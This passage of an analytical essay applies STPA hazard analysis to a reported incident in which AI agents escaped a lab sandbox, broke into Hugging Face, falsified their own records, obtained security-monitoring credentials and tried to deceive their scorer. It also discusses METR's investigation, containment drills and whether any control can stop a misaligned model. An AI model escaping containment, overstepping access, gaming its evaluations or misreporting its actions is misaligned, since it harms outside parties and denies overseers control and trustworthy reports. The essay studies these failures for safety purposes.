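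This comparison has the benefit of hindsight. STPA would not have found the particular flaws that the agents used, some of which were unknown even to the company that makes the software. But it would have led an analyst to ask what happens if the sandbox fails, and to conclude that the agents could reach other companies without anyone knowing. An analyst could have drawn that conclusion in June, because by then OpenAI had already seen agents reach the internet.

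The comparison also shows why a laboratory needs both kinds of work. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and scaffold that customers get. Such a large drop suggests that the scaffold is at least as important as the model, which is consistent with Roesner and Kohno's comparison of scaffolds, but a model test produced this evidence. The result could also mislead by itself, because if the rate per agent falls a hundredfold while the number of agents grows a hundredfold, the expected number of incidents stays the same.

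### Whether the incident was just carelessness

In IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox—and caused chaos*, Colin Shea-Blymyer of CSET, the Georgetown research centre, said that OpenAI was "maybe a little sloppy with their evals". Rafe Pilling of the security firm Sophos thought such tests should run in an environment with no internet connection. On this view, a better sandbox would be enough, without a new kind of analysis.

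They may well be right about tests of cyberattacks, since a fully disconnected environment would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. But agents that help build a successor need code, data, chips and a way to deliver their work, so a laboratory cannot disconnect them from everything that matters. Analysts using STPA also look for carelessness, because it usually has causes, such as more evaluations than the staff can follow.

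ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that Anthropic and Meta later made admissions similar to OpenAI's about their own systems, and METR notes that agents from other companies have also set up improvised message boards. OpenAI's containment failed again in September, when a model in training reached the internet despite a major effort to prevent this. By then, OpenAI's detection had improved far more than its containment.

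### A method without probabilities

STPA lists things that could go wrong but does not estimate how likely any of them is. A laboratory that finds 200 possible causes still has to decide which to deal with first. A government deciding whether to allow RSI at all needs something like the expected damage $r$ in Conitzer's games, which STPA cannot supply.

Leveson deliberately leaves out probabilities. Engineers can estimate how often a valve sticks by watching many valves, but nobody has a record of how often staff misjudge a message board written by agents. An invented number might be worse than none if it leads people to believe the risk is under control.

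This is a good defence for hazards that nobody has seen before. For other hazards, the analysis can show what to measure. A laboratory could stage 50 escapes at random times, including nights and weekends, and count how often staff stop the run within an hour. If they succeeded every time, the true failure rate would probably be below 6 per cent, because at that rate 50 successes in a row would happen less than 5 per cent of the time ($0.94^{50} \approx 0.045$). A 6 per cent failure rate would still be high if one escape could be catastrophic.

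### What outsiders can find out

A second objection is that only the laboratory has the information such an analysis needs. METR's investigation strongly supports this objection. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They began with about 285 records that OpenAI had selected and had about 1,300 by the end, and the additional records led them to revise their report substantially. They could not run the research model or search OpenAI's data themselves. The agreement excluded the questions of how the behaviour arose in training and whether the safeguards worked, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published version.

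Even with full access, people could not have read all the records, since many ran to millions of tokens. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do most of the reading. It made errors that they did not notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They saw no sign that it lied, but could not rule this out. Investigations of large incidents therefore already depend on AI reviewers that may have the same faults as the models they review.

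The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to go further by tracing misbehaviour to particular training runs and judging whether the developer's remedies would address the causes, and that this work could take weeks or months.

Part of the answer is for the laboratory to carry out the analysis and for outsiders to check it. A diagram of who may stop a run, and what they see when they decide, reveals much less about training methods than code or model weights would. OpenAI published a detailed timeline about six weeks after the attack, so companies can disclose such things when they choose to. But it did so because Hugging Face had already made the break-in public, and a laboratory whose agents damaged only its own systems might say nothing.

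### Why models are easier to regulate

A regulator can count models, set a threshold for computing power and give every model the same test, but these methods are harder to apply to a development system, which has no obvious boundary and may change every week. Inspectors could also end up checking a tidy hazard analysis that nobody uses.

Despite these advantages, a test required only before release would not have covered the prototype behind most of the July attack. A company could instead be required to analyse the whole system once its model has certain capabilities. Inspectors could then check the analysis by watching a drill. If the company states that on-call staff can stop any run within 30 minutes, an inspector can pick a run and ask them to stop it.

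### When no surrounding system is strong enough

The most serious objection is that a sufficiently capable and misaligned model may defeat any system built around it. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect this, and parts of the July incident suggest it too. The agents found unknown flaws, falsified some of their own records, and by 19 July had obtained login details for OpenAI's security monitoring software. OpenAI's response includes several independent layers of protection, so that a flaw in one does not give access to the rest. This helps against agents that find one flaw at a time, but a model that could find a flaw in every layer would still get through.

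Leveson's method has no special remedy for such a model, but it can show that any remedy would have to come before the model is trained. Training a model is a control action, and it is unsafe if nobody can enforce the necessary limits once the model exists. If the analysts find no way to contain a planned model, the laboratory should not train it until it has good evidence that the model would not need containing. That evidence has to come from alignment research and tests of models, so systems-level analysis cannot replace either.

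The July agents were well short of this level. They misunderstood how OpenAI scored them and wrote openly about their attempts to deceive the scorer. OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive people. Largely because of this, investigators could reconstruct what had happened, which might be harder with a more capable model. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators, speaking personally, called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".
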